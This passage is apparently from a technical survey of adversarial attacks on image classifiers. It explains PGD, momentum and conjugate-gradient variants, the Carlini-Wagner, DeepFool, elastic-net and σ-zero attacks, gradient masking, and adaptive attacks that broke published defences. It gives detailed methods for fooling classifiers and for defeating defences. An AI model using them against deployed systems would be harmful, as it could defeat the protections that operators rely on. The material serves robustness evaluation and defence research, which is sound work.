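The margin is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Its gradient also doesn't vanish when the network is very confident, while the cross-entropy gradient shrinks towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1. Croce and Hein proposed dividing the margin by the gap between the largest and third-largest logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change the result, called the difference of logits ratio (DLR).

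Switching between these losses adds almost no computation, because only the arithmetic after the logits changes. Each target class needs its own run, so the computation grows with the number of classes tried.

### The min-max problem

PGD gives an approximate solution to the inner half of the nested problem behind adversarial training. Mądry and colleagues write the whole problem as

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ],

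where θ stands for the network's weights and E for the average over images and their labels. Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

If the inner maximum is below ln 2, about 0.69, the correct class keeps a probability above one half under every allowed perturbation, so the image has no adversarial example within the budget. But PGD finds only a lower bound on this maximum, so a low loss under PGD doesn't guarantee that no adversarial example exists.

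The developer holds the perturbed images fixed while updating the weights. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation, supports this shortcut. For a smooth loss, it implies that computing the gradient at the worst perturbation and moving the weights a small step against it lowers the worst-case loss. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because common network layers aren't smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In practice, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

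Training with seven PGD steps takes eight forward and backward passes per batch instead of one. Mądry and colleagues didn't use restarts in training, because each image gets a new random start each time it comes up.

They also found that robust classification needs a larger network. Some small networks trained against PGD ended up giving the same class for every image, although the same networks could learn the task from clean images. For CIFAR-10, they made the layers of a standard network ten times wider. It classified 95.2% of clean images correctly after ordinary training and 87.3% after adversarial training. They reported these accuracies for their adversarially trained networks in 2017:

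| Attack | MNIST, L∞ 0.3 | CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | not reported | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | not reported | 45.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% | not reported |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% | not reported |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% | not reported |

FGSM alone reduced an undefended MNIST network to 6.4% accuracy. The CIFAR-10 result was a large advance at the time but is now far below the best results on RobustBench.

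### Momentum and conjugate gradients

Plain PGD computes each step from the current gradient alone. Several variants also use earlier gradients, which can keep the attack from zigzagging or getting stuck at a poor local maximum.

Dong and colleagues added momentum, a running total of past gradients:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇ₓL(xₜ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(xₜ, y)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁).

The decay factor μ sets how much of the old total carries over, and setting it to 0 gives the basic iterative method again. Dividing each gradient by its L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries, keeps one large gradient from dominating the total. The step size α is ε divided by the number of steps, so the attack can't leave the budget and needs no projection. On Inception v3, the plain iterative attack already had 100.0% white-box success, so momentum couldn't improve it. Against Inception v4, adversarial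 images made on Inception v3 succeeded 48.8% of the time with momentum and 22.8% without it.

Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD applies momentum to the image's movement instead of to the gradient. It first computes where a plain PGD step would lead, a point z, and then moves to

xₖ₊₁ = project(xₖ + 0.75 · (z − xₖ) + 0.25 · (xₖ − xₖ₋₁)).

The last term repeats a quarter of the previous move. Auto-PGD also adjusts its step size, which starts at 2ε. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57 and 70, and then at shorter intervals. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves it if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best point found so far. The attack explores widely at first and searches more locally later, and a longer run spends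 more steps exploring.

Yamamura, Sato and colleagues (2022), in *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method*, kept this step-size rule but changed the direction. Their Auto Conjugate Gradient attack (ACG) replaces the gradient with

sₖ = gₖ + βₖ · sₖ₋₁,

where gₖ is the current gradient and sₖ₋₁ the previous direction. The formula resembles momentum, but the attack recalculates the weight β at every step from the change in the gradient, yₖ₋₁ = gₖ₋₁ − gₖ:

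βₖ = −(gₖ · yₖ₋₁) / (sₖ₋₁ · yₖ₋₁).

When the weight is negative, the attack subtracts part of its previous direction. If the denominator is zero, the attack sets β to zero and follows the gradient. The formula comes from a method for solving linear equations. On a simple bowl-shaped function of n variables, that method reaches the exact minimum within n steps if each step has the ideal length. This guarantee doesn't hold for neural networks, because their loss surfaces have many peaks.

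To see the difference between the updates, suppose the gradient is (1, 1) at the first point and (1, −0.5) at the second. The three methods then choose different second steps:

| Method | Direction before taking signs | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | (1, −0.5) | up | down |
| Momentum, μ = 1 | (1.17, 0.17) | up | up |
| Conjugate gradient, β = 0.5 | (1.5, 0) | up | unchanged |

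The second entry of the gradient has changed sign, so the best second value probably lies between the two points. Plain PGD reverses the direction of the second value, momentum keeps moving it further past the likely best value, and the conjugate-gradient update raises the first value without changing the second.

Yamamura and colleagues tested ACG on 64 defended networks from RobustBench. With five restarts, it succeeded more often than Auto-PGD on 63 of them, in nearly the same running time. On about three-quarters of the networks, one 100-step run of ACG did at least as well as five runs of Auto-PGD. The margins were small, however, and the difference between the five-restart attacks ranged from −0.21 to 1.01 points across 17 CIFAR-100 networks. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) rescales β and retunes the step size. On CIFAR-10 and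 CIFAR-100, this version did better than ACG in runs of up to about 200 steps but worse in runs of 400 or more. On ImageNet, it did better at every length.

### Is PGD the strongest first-order attack?

A first-order attack uses the gradient of the loss but no information about curvature. Mądry and colleagues called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary. They conjectured that no other first-order attack would find much higher maxima of the loss, and that a network robust to PGD would therefore resist all such attacks. In their experiments, PGD runs from many random starts ended at different points with similar losses, and networks trained against PGD also withstood the other attacks they tried. They acknowledged that isolated higher maxima might exist, but argued that gradient methods would struggle to find them. They compared the idea to modern cryptography, which aims for security against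 any opponent with limited computing time.

For their own networks, the conjecture has held up fairly well. Croce and Hein reduced the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy to 44.28% with a targeted version of Auto-PGD, and to 44.04% with their full AutoAttack suite, compared with 45.8% in the original paper. Mądry's group also ran a public contest to break their MNIST network, *mnist challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). Their own 100-step PGD reduced its accuracy to 92.52%, or to 89.62% with 50 restarts. By the time the contest closed in 2022, the best attack had reduced it to 88.00%. Another entry, Square Attack, reduced it to 88.25% using random search and no gradients.

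PGD has been less effective against networks with other defences, and much of the difference comes from the choice of loss. Croce and Hein tested 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. The table shows average robust accuracy, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. The PGD row uses momentum and a step of ε/4. Of the six settings they tried, this one most often gave the lowest robust accuracy.

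| Attack | Cross-entropy | Logit margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| Auto-PGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy lowered average robust accuracy by 4 to 5 points, while the better search procedure lowered it by 1 to 2. The loss can matter far more for individual networks. One 2020 defence had a robust accuracy of 71.40% against Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 49.40% against Auto-PGD on DLR, and 37.54% when the targeted version of DLR was run against nine classes in turn. All three attacks are first-order, so robustness to PGD on cross-entropy does not imply robustness to gradient attacks in general.

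Liu and colleagues reported similar results in 2026 with an attack called Sequential Difference Maximization (SDM). SDM first lowers the probability of the correct class, then lowers the probabilities of other classes in turn so that the strongest wrong one rises. They ran it for 500 steps on four CIFAR-10 networks, each adversarially trained by a different method. It fooled the networks on an average of 54.3% of images, compared with 49.3% for PGD on cross-entropy and 52.5% for a Carlini-Wagner attack confined to the same budget. SDM's lead over PGD was 2.2 percentage points on the network trained by Mądry's original method and 5.9 to 6.0 points on the other three.

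The search procedure can also affect how well an attack works. The Frank-Wolfe method, an older optimisation technique, needs no projection. Under an L∞ budget, each step finds the corner of the allowed region that FGSM would choose from the current gradient and moves the image part of the way there, so the image always stays inside the region. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that Frank-Wolfe lowered accuracy more than PGD did for all three model types and both datasets tested.

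No single replacement for PGD has emerged from these comparisons. Sheatsley and colleagues combined parts of known attacks into 576 attacks and ran them on seven datasets. The attacks' ranking changed with the data, the norm, the computing budget and whether the network had been adversarially trained.

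## How does the Carlini-Wagner attack find the smallest change that works?

The Carlini-Wagner attack takes an image and a target class t, and searches for the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier choose t. Unlike FGSM and PGD, it doesn't need a perturbation budget set in advance. Szegedy and colleagues posed the same minimum-distance problem in 2013. Both methods replace the constraint that the classifier must choose t with a penalty, but Carlini and Wagner changed the loss, the optimiser and the method of keeping pixel values valid. Either method may miss the smallest perturbation.

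### The objective

The L2 version of the attack solves

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ) over δ, subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1,

where

f(x′) = max( max(zᵢ for i ≠ t) − z_t, −κ ).

The inner difference is the strongest other logit minus the target's logit, so it is positive while another class leads and negative once the target leads. The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ, so increasing the target's lead beyond κ doesn't reduce the loss any further. The constant c multiplies the loss here, whereas in Szegedy's version it multiplied the distance, so a large c now puts more weight on reaching the target class than on keeping the change small.

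If the logits are 7, 3 and 1 and the third class is the target, f is 6. Suppose a perturbation changes the logits to 4, 2 and 5, so the target leads by 1. With κ = 0, f has reached its floor of 0, and the attacker can lower the objective further only by shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 10, f is −1, and the attacker can still lower f by increasing the lead.

### Why logits instead of probabilities

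Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f on 1,000 MNIST attacks. The table gives their results for randomly chosen targets. The mean distances cover only the successful attacks.

| Loss | Success rate | Mean L2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy for the target class | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between probabilities, cut off at zero | 44% | 3.22 |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
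| Shortfall of the target's probability below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithmic function of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Gap between logits, cut off at zero | 100% | 3.47 |
| Smoothed gap between logits | 100% | 3.53 |

Of the four losses that always succeeded, the gap between logits produced the shortest perturbations on average. The gap between probabilities had a lower mean, 3.22, but it failed on more than half of the images, presumably the harder ones. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, needed perturbations about 25% longer than the gap between logits did.

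Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to the softmax. If the target trails by 15 logits, its probability is about 0.0000003, and raising its logit by 1 adds only about 0.0000005. The attacker needs an enormous c for that gain to outweigh the distance penalty for changing the image. Near the decision boundary, the same rise of 1 adds more than 0.2 to the probability, so the same c makes the distance term negligible and the attack stops limiting the size of the perturbation. For the loss based on a probability of 0.5, the average c was about a million. A loss based on the gap between logits avoids this problem because narrowing the gap by 1 always lowers the loss by 1. Carlini and Wagner also found that the target's logit rose almost linearly between a clean image and its adversarial example.

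They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, but it fits less well, since minus the logarithm of a small probability is steep, not flat. Another disadvantage of cross-entropy is that it has no floor, so it keeps rewarding larger perturbations when the model already predicts the target class.

### Keeping the pixels valid

Many optimisers can't handle the limits on pixel values directly. Carlini and Wagner therefore write each changed value as

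xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and search over w instead of δ. The tanh function always lies between −1 and 1, so every choice of w gives a valid image. Setting wᵢ to 0 gives a pixel value of 0.5, 2 gives 0.982 and −3 gives 0.002. The drawback is that nearly black and nearly white pixels respond slowly, because a pixel value v changes at a rate of 2v(1 − v) as w changes.

Carlini and Wagner compared the tanh substitution with two kinds of clipping. Clipping the image after each step disturbs optimisers with momentum, because it changes the image between their steps. Clipping inside the objective gives a value far past its limit a gradient of zero, so it may never return to the valid range. With the gap between logits as the loss, the mean distance was 3.47 with tanh, 3.41 with clipping after each step and 4.11 with clipping inside the objective. The tanh substitution therefore did not produce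 smaller perturbations than clipping after each step, but it has the advantage of working with any optimiser.

Carlini and Wagner chose the Adam optimizer, which uses running averages of each variable's past gradients to set that variable's step size. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum produced equally good perturbations but took longer.

### A binary search on c

Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that makes the attack succeed. A perfect optimiser would find the smallest successful perturbation with any sufficiently large c, because c no longer affects the objective once f has reached its floor. But real optimisers take steps of finite size, and a large c makes those steps overshoot. On MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while with c above 1 it always succeeded but returned larger perturbations.

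Take a case with only one quantity to choose, the length d of the perturbation. Suppose the target trails by 6 − 4d logits and κ is 0. The smallest successful length is then 1.5, and the objective is

d² + c · max(6 − 4d, 0).

The attacker searches for c between 0 and 16, always trying the midpoint of the remaining range. Each trial starts at d = 0 and takes 20 steps of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1. A step replaces d with 0.8d + 0.4c if the target class scores below another class, and with 0.8d if the target class scores highest. The attacker records the smallest d that succeeds.

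| Trial | Range for c | c tried | Shortest successful d | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 16 | 8 | 1.638 | lower c |
| 2 | 0 to 8 | 4 | 1.600 | lower c |
| 3 | 0 to 4 | 2 | 1.561 | lower c |
| 4 | 0 to 2 | 1 | 1.503 | lower c |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | none | raise c |
| 6 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 | none | raise c |
| 7 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.875 | 1.515 | lower c |

With c = 8, the first step reaches d = 3.2, more than twice the necessary length, and later steps cross the boundary without landing close to it. With c = 0.5, d settles at 1, where the distance term balances the loss but the change is still too small for the target class to win. The attacker keeps the smallest successful change from all the trials, 1.503, which comes from the fourth trial rather than the last.

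Carlini and Wagner run 20 rounds of this search, with 10,000 Adam steps in each. On 70% of images in their tests, the smallest successful c gave a perturbation within 5% of the best one for any c, and on 98% it was within 30%. They also suggest repeating the descent from random points near the image, because a single run can end in a poor local minimum.

### The confidence parameter

With κ = 0, the attack stops raising the target class's score once it equals the highest score among the other classes, so the classifier barely misclassifies the image. Such an image often fails to fool a different network. Carlini and Wagner trained two MNIST networks, each on half of the training data, and used adversarial examples for one to attack the other. The success rate rose steadily with κ and was close to 100% at κ = 20 and above. A larger κ also requires a larger perturbation, so attackers usually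 set κ to 0 when measuring the size of the perturbation and raise it when they can't see the target network's weights.

### The L0 and L∞ versions

The L0 norm jumps between whole numbers and has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner get round this by running the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels:

1. Run the L2 attack, changing only the pixels still in the set.
2. For each pixel, multiply its change by the gradient of f at the adversarial example. This estimates how much the pixel contributed to the misclassification.
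3. Restore the pixel that contributed least to its clean value and remove it from the set.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, then return the last success.

Each run starts from the previous solution, which saves many steps. When the attack removed the pixel with the smallest change, instead of the one with the smallest estimated contribution, it ended with 1.5 times as many changed pixels. The procedure never puts a pixel back, so it can miss a smaller set that needs a pixel it has already removed.

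The L∞ norm has a gradient, but only for the largest change. If two pixels have changed by 0.50 and 0.49, the penalty pushes down the first and ignores the second, which may then grow to 0.51 while the first shrinks. Gradient descent can go back and forth like this without making progress. Carlini and Wagner instead set a threshold τ and penalise every change by the amount it exceeds τ:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(δᵢ − τ, 0).

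The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever the attack gets every change below τ, Carlini and Wagner multiply τ by 0.9 and run the attack again. Reaching 0.013, the mean L∞ distance they report for CIFAR-10, takes about 41 reductions. For both norms, they start with a very small c and double it until the attack succeeds.

### Why rounding can undo the attack

The optimiser treats pixel values as continuous, but image files store only whole levels. Rounding barely affects FGSM with a budget of 0.1, where most values move by about 25 levels. The L2 attack's mean distance of 0.33 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to a root-mean-square change of only 1.5 levels per value, and rounding returns any value that moved by less than half a level to its clean value. With κ = 0, the target class's logit may be only 0.01 above the next highest, so rounding can restore the correct label.

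When rounding stops an image from being adversarial, Carlini and Wagner change one pixel value at a time by whole levels until it is adversarial again. This repair never failed in their tests, and they measured their success rates on rounded images. A distance measured before rounding may be impossible to achieve in an ordinary image file.

### The test against defensive distillation

Carlini and Wagner developed the attack to test defensive distillation, a defence by Nicolas Papernot and colleagues that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defence divides the logits by a constant T, the temperature, before applying softmax. The developer trains one network this way, then trains a second network with the same architecture to reproduce the first network's probabilities for each training image at the same temperature. The second network then classifies new images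 with T set to 1.

Training at T = 100 makes the network produce logits about 100 times larger. In Carlini and Wagner's networks, the average sum of the absolute logits rose from 5.8 to 482. At T = 1, such large logits give every wrong class a probability so close to zero that 32-bit arithmetic often rounds both it and the gradient to exactly zero. The L-BFGS attack then has no gradient to follow. It worked again when Carlini and Wagner used their logit loss in it. FGSM still failed after they divided the logits by T, and they couldn't explain why.

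Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation in a short note, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016). They modified an existing attack by reducing the inputs to the softmax and making two other small changes. On MNIST, the modified attack got 96.4% of images classified as the chosen target class, and it changed 4.7% of the pixels on average, or about 37 of 784.

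For the full test, they trained small convolutional networks with 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, and distilled versions with T = 100. They attacked the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. Their attacks succeeded on 100% of images in every case, with these mean distances for random targets:

| Norm | MNIST, undefended | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, distilled |
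|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 (pixels) | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

The 100% success rate means little without the distances, because Carlini and Wagner counted a success however large the perturbation was. The distances show that distillation offered little protection. On CIFAR-10 they grew by about 80% in L2 and L∞, more than Carlini and Wagner's phrase "almost no value" suggests, but the mean L∞ change on the distilled network was still only about 6 levels out of 255. Among MNIST networks trained at temperatures from 1 to 100, the mean L2 distance had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05).

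Carlini and Wagner also broke the defence without using the distilled network's gradients. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for an ordinary MNIST network and used them on the distilled one. The success rate reached 100% at κ = 40, twice the value needed for transfer between two ordinary networks. They recommend that anyone proposing a defence test it against both a strong direct attack and a transfer attack.

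### Following the decision boundary

DeepFool, which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard introduced in 2015, has no penalty constant to tune. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, so each wrong class l has a flat boundary with the correct class y at an L2 distance of

|z_l − z_y| / ‖∇z_l − ∇z_y‖₂.

Suppose one wrong class trails by 3 logits and the gap closes at 6 logits per unit of distance, while another trails by 2 logits and the gap closes at 2 per unit. The first boundary is 0.5 away and the second is 1 away, so DeepFool moves towards the first. It then recomputes the gradients and repeats until the label changes. This usually takes only a few steps, but DeepFool has no step for moving back towards the clean image. On Inception v3, Carlini and Wagner measured a mean L2 distance of 0.91 for DeepFool and 0.32 for their own attack when any wrong class counted as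 a success.

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2020) adds the missing pull towards the clean image. At each step, the attack finds two points on the estimated boundary, the one nearest to the current image and the one nearest to the clean image, and moves to a weighted average of them. It overshoots slightly to help it cross the true boundary. Each time it finds an adversarial example, it moves the image 10% of the way back to the clean one and continues, so it follows the boundary towards adversarial examples closer to the clean image.

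This attack has no step size to tune. Multiplying all the logits by a constant doesn't change its result, so the larger logits that distillation produces should not stop it. It still depends on a useful linear estimate of the boundary, and it can fail badly when a defence makes the gradients misleading.

### Attacks that change few values

A squared L2 penalty does little to discourage small changes. Changing a value by 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the penalty, so the attack spreads small changes over the whole image. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, add an L1 penalty, which grows in proportion to each change:

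minimise c · f(x + δ) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂², subject to 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1.

With β = 0, this elastic-net attack has the same objective as Carlini and Wagner's. For larger β, the tanh substitution works poorly, and changing β hardly affects its result. Chen and colleagues instead follow each gradient step with a shrinking step, which resets any pixel value within β of its clean value and moves every other value β closer to its clean value. With β = 0.01, a pixel that has moved from 0.400 to 0.405 goes back to 0.400, while one that has moved from 0.400 to 0.470 goes to 0.460. On MNIST, nearly 99% of the adversarial examples they made for an undefended network also fooled a distilled one.

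Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, a paper published at the ICLR 2025 conference, minimise the L0 norm more directly. They replace the count of changed values with a smooth approximation:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 counts as 0.99 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. The attack sums these counts, divides by the number of values in the image, and adds the resulting sparsity term to a logit-gap loss that falls to zero after a misclassification. While the classifier is right, the logit-gap loss dominates and the attack works towards an error. After an error, only the sparsity term is left, so there is no need to search for c.

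The approximation alone would leave many tiny changes, so σ-zero also sets every change smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the image is adversarial and lowers it otherwise. Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with other attacks on adversarially trained networks, allowing each attack up to 1,000 steps. They counted changes to a pixel's red, green and blue values separately.

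| Attack | CIFAR-10: median values changed | CIFAR-10: seconds per image | ImageNet: median values changed | ImageNet: seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic-net | 90 | 1.92 | 572 | 11.43 |
| Fast minimum-norm | 26 | 0.59 | 58 | 4.28 |
| Brendel-Bethge | 16 | 4.68 | 31 | 178.06 |
| σ-zero | 11 | 0.73 | 23 | 5.72 |

The Brendel-Bethge attack starts from an image that the network already gets wrong and moves along the network's decision boundary towards the clean image. On a CIFAR-10 network trained to resist L1 perturbations, it changed a median of 34 values, compared with 32 for σ-zero, but took about 12 times as long. The elastic-net attack is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it minimises a mixture of L1 and L2, not L0, which is the number of changed values.

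### Cost and use compared with fixed-budget attacks

Carlini and Wagner's full search takes 200,000 forward and 200,000 backward passes for one image and one target, compared with 60 of each for PGD with 20 steps and three restarts. Adam usually comes within 5% of its final result in the first 1,000 of its 10,000 steps, so much of the search could be skipped with little loss. The attack is still too slow for adversarial training.

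*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks with a limit of 2,000 passes per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. It had to reduce the Carlini-Wagner attack's default number of steps to stay within that limit. It also turned fixed-budget attacks into minimum-distance attacks by running them at up to ten budgets, doubling the budget after a failure and halving it after a success until there was a range to search.

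Their score, called optimality, compares each attack's distances with the smallest distance that any tested attack found for each image. A score of 100% means that the attack matched the best result on every image. These are the L2 scores of the best implementation of each attack on two CIFAR-10 networks:

| Attack | Undefended network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, targeted, with budget search | 98.9% | 97.5% |
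| Decoupled direction and norm | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| Fast adaptive boundary | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 50.0% |

The Carlini-Wagner attack came within 3 points of the best L2 attack with about 0.5% of its original computation. The choice of implementation mattered more, since another one scored only 65.3% on the undefended network. The L∞ version scored at most 61.0% on that network, compared with 99.5% for targeted Auto-PGD. DeepFool scored low partly because it stops early, and its best implementations used fewer than 200 passes.

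Fixed-budget attacks can therefore measure distances well if the attacker searches over budgets. A minimum-distance attack provides the same information with one run per image. If the smallest distances found for five images are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.3, robust accuracy is 60% at a budget of 0.5 and 20% at a budget of 1. A single PGD run at 0.5 would give only the 60% figure.

The full curve matters because the ranking of defences depends on the budget. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 defended CIFAR-10 networks, and 17 of them moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking when the budget changed. It also compared ensembles of minimum-distance attacks with AutoAttack on 13 networks not used to choose the ensembles. With up to 12,000 passes per image, the ensembles matched or exceeded AutoAttack's optimality on 12 networks in L2 and 10 in L∞. AutoAttack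 used up to 7,566 passes for a single budget, and the paper had to estimate its curve from ten budgets. Most of the L∞ differences were below one percentage point, so AutoAttack remains a strong choice for a fixed L∞ budget.

The original Carlini-Wagner attack is not in their pool of seven attacks. Several of the newer methods adjust the size of the perturbation directly instead of searching over c. The fast minimum-norm attack, for example, shrinks the allowed radius after a success and enlarges it after a failure, so it finds an adversarial example and reduces the perturbation in the same run.

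## If an attack finds nothing, is there nothing to find?

An image may have an adversarial example even if an attack fails to find one, so measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on robustness. If it is 60%, the share of images with no adversarial example within the budget could be anywhere from zero to 60%. Stronger attacks can lower the bound by finding more adversarial examples, which anyone can verify by checking the new image's label and its distance from the original. Only a proof can show that an image has no adversarial example within the budget.

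### Why attacks fail

Some failures come from the attacker's choices. A long fixed step overshoots the peak of the loss, a few short steps never reach it, and cross-entropy can be higher for a perturbation that leaves the label unchanged than for one that changes it. Other failures come from gradient masking, where the network's gradients no longer lead towards the adversarial examples that surround an image, whether or not the designer intended this.

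Computer arithmetic can also hide the gradient, as it did in the defensively distilled networks. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

∇ₓL = Σ pᵢ · (∇zᵢ − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes i,

so a wrong class's probability pᵢ multiplies every term. Software usually computes the part for the correct class separately, as (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y. Once the correct logit leads by more than about 17, 32-bit arithmetic rounds p_y to exactly 1, and this part disappears. The attack then tries to raise the wrong logits but no longer tries to lower the correct one. Beyond a lead of about 104, the wrong probabilities round to zero too, and nothing remains of the gradient.

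In *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) bound this error. The rounding error has a fixed maximum size, so it matters most when the gradient is tiny. To reduce its effect, they multiply all the logits by t/Δ before computing the loss, where Δ is the gap between the two largest logits. With logits of 50, 20 and 10 and t = 1, the correct class's probability drops from almost exactly 1 to 0.61, and the gradient is no longer close to zero. They choose t to minimize the worst-case relative error, which gives t ≈ 1.28 for a two-class classifier. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they report stronger attacks with this loss than with cross-entropy, the logit margin or DLR.

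Croce and Hein had encountered the problem in a published CIFAR-10 defence. The network classified 81.30% of clean images correctly, and its accuracy was still 79.67% after an Auto-PGD attack using the cross-entropy loss. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant made ordinary PGD far more effective, although this doesn't change the network's predictions. Auto-PGD with a targeted DLR loss reduced the accuracy to 41.16%.

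### Defences that hid the gradient

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients. The paper's new attacks broke six of these completely and the seventh partly, while staying within the perturbation budgets the designers had set.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A small change to the pixel usually leaves the row as it was, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the real network forwards but replaced the encoding's jumps with a smooth ramp when they computed the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it for many steps still leads to adversarial examples. The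 designers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 0.031 per pixel value. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

Another defence resized and padded each ImageNet image at random before classifying it. A gradient computed for one random draw is a poor guide to the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over many draws. The designers had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random choices as "computationally impossible". Their own strongest attack reduced accuracy to 32.8%. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 0.0%, even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong in all ten trials.

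A third defence, PixelDefend, passes each image through a long generative process meant to remove the perturbation. Gradients tend to vanish over so many stages, and the designers thought it impractical to attack the whole system. Athalye and colleagues attacked it using an approximate gradient for the generative process, and lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

The partial success was against Defense-GAN, which replaces an image with a similar one from a generative model. The attack fooled it on only 45% of MNIST images. The two defences that did not mask gradients were the adversarial training of Mądry's group and a variant of it. Athalye and colleagues could not lower the reported accuracy of either.

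They also listed five signs that an attack is failing because of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation succeeds on fewer than 100% of images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A much larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

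Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its designers' own results. Their white-box attack left its accuracy at 80%, while adversarial examples made on a different network reduced it to 67%. But a network can mask its gradients without showing any of the five signs, so their absence is only weak evidence that the gradients aren't masked.

Simple arithmetic can also expose a bad evaluation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L∞ budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must give that grey image a single label, so its robust accuracy can't exceed 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes. In its original evaluation, one ensemble defence scored nearly 40% at this budget.

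### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after studying the complete defence. Hardly any papers on new defences tested one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. That year, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke all thirteen of the recent defences they had selected from three leading conferences. These included the ensemble with the impossible figure, which kept only 5% accuracy at a budget of 0.031. They chose the defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate the failure rate among all defences, but they reported every defence they chose. Most of the thirteen were no more robust than an undefended or ordinary adversarially trained network.

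The original tests had failed for several reasons. Many designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Others had attacked every component of the defence at once, which made the loss hard to optimise, or had chosen a loss that could rise without bringing the image closer to a wrong label. Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the designers' own.

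In one generative classifier, for example, each class score combined four loss terms, and a further test rejected images with unusual scores. Only one of the four terms had much influence. Tramèr and colleagues reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 1%, with a perturbation limit of 8/255, by optimising that term alone and matching the class scores of a clean image from another class to pass the rejection test. Another defence trained the network with a new loss based on squared distances, but its designers had tested it with attacks that used cross-entropy. An attack that used the squared distances reduced accuracy to less than 0.5%.

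A defence called k-winners-take-all deliberately masks gradients. In each layer it keeps only the k largest values and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image can alter which values it keeps and make the output jump. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the general slope of the loss from 20,000 small random changes to the image and followed it for 100 PGD steps. This reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network from 50.0% to 0.16%. The network would have been more robust without the defence.

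They conclude that no one can automate adaptive attacks, since no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack

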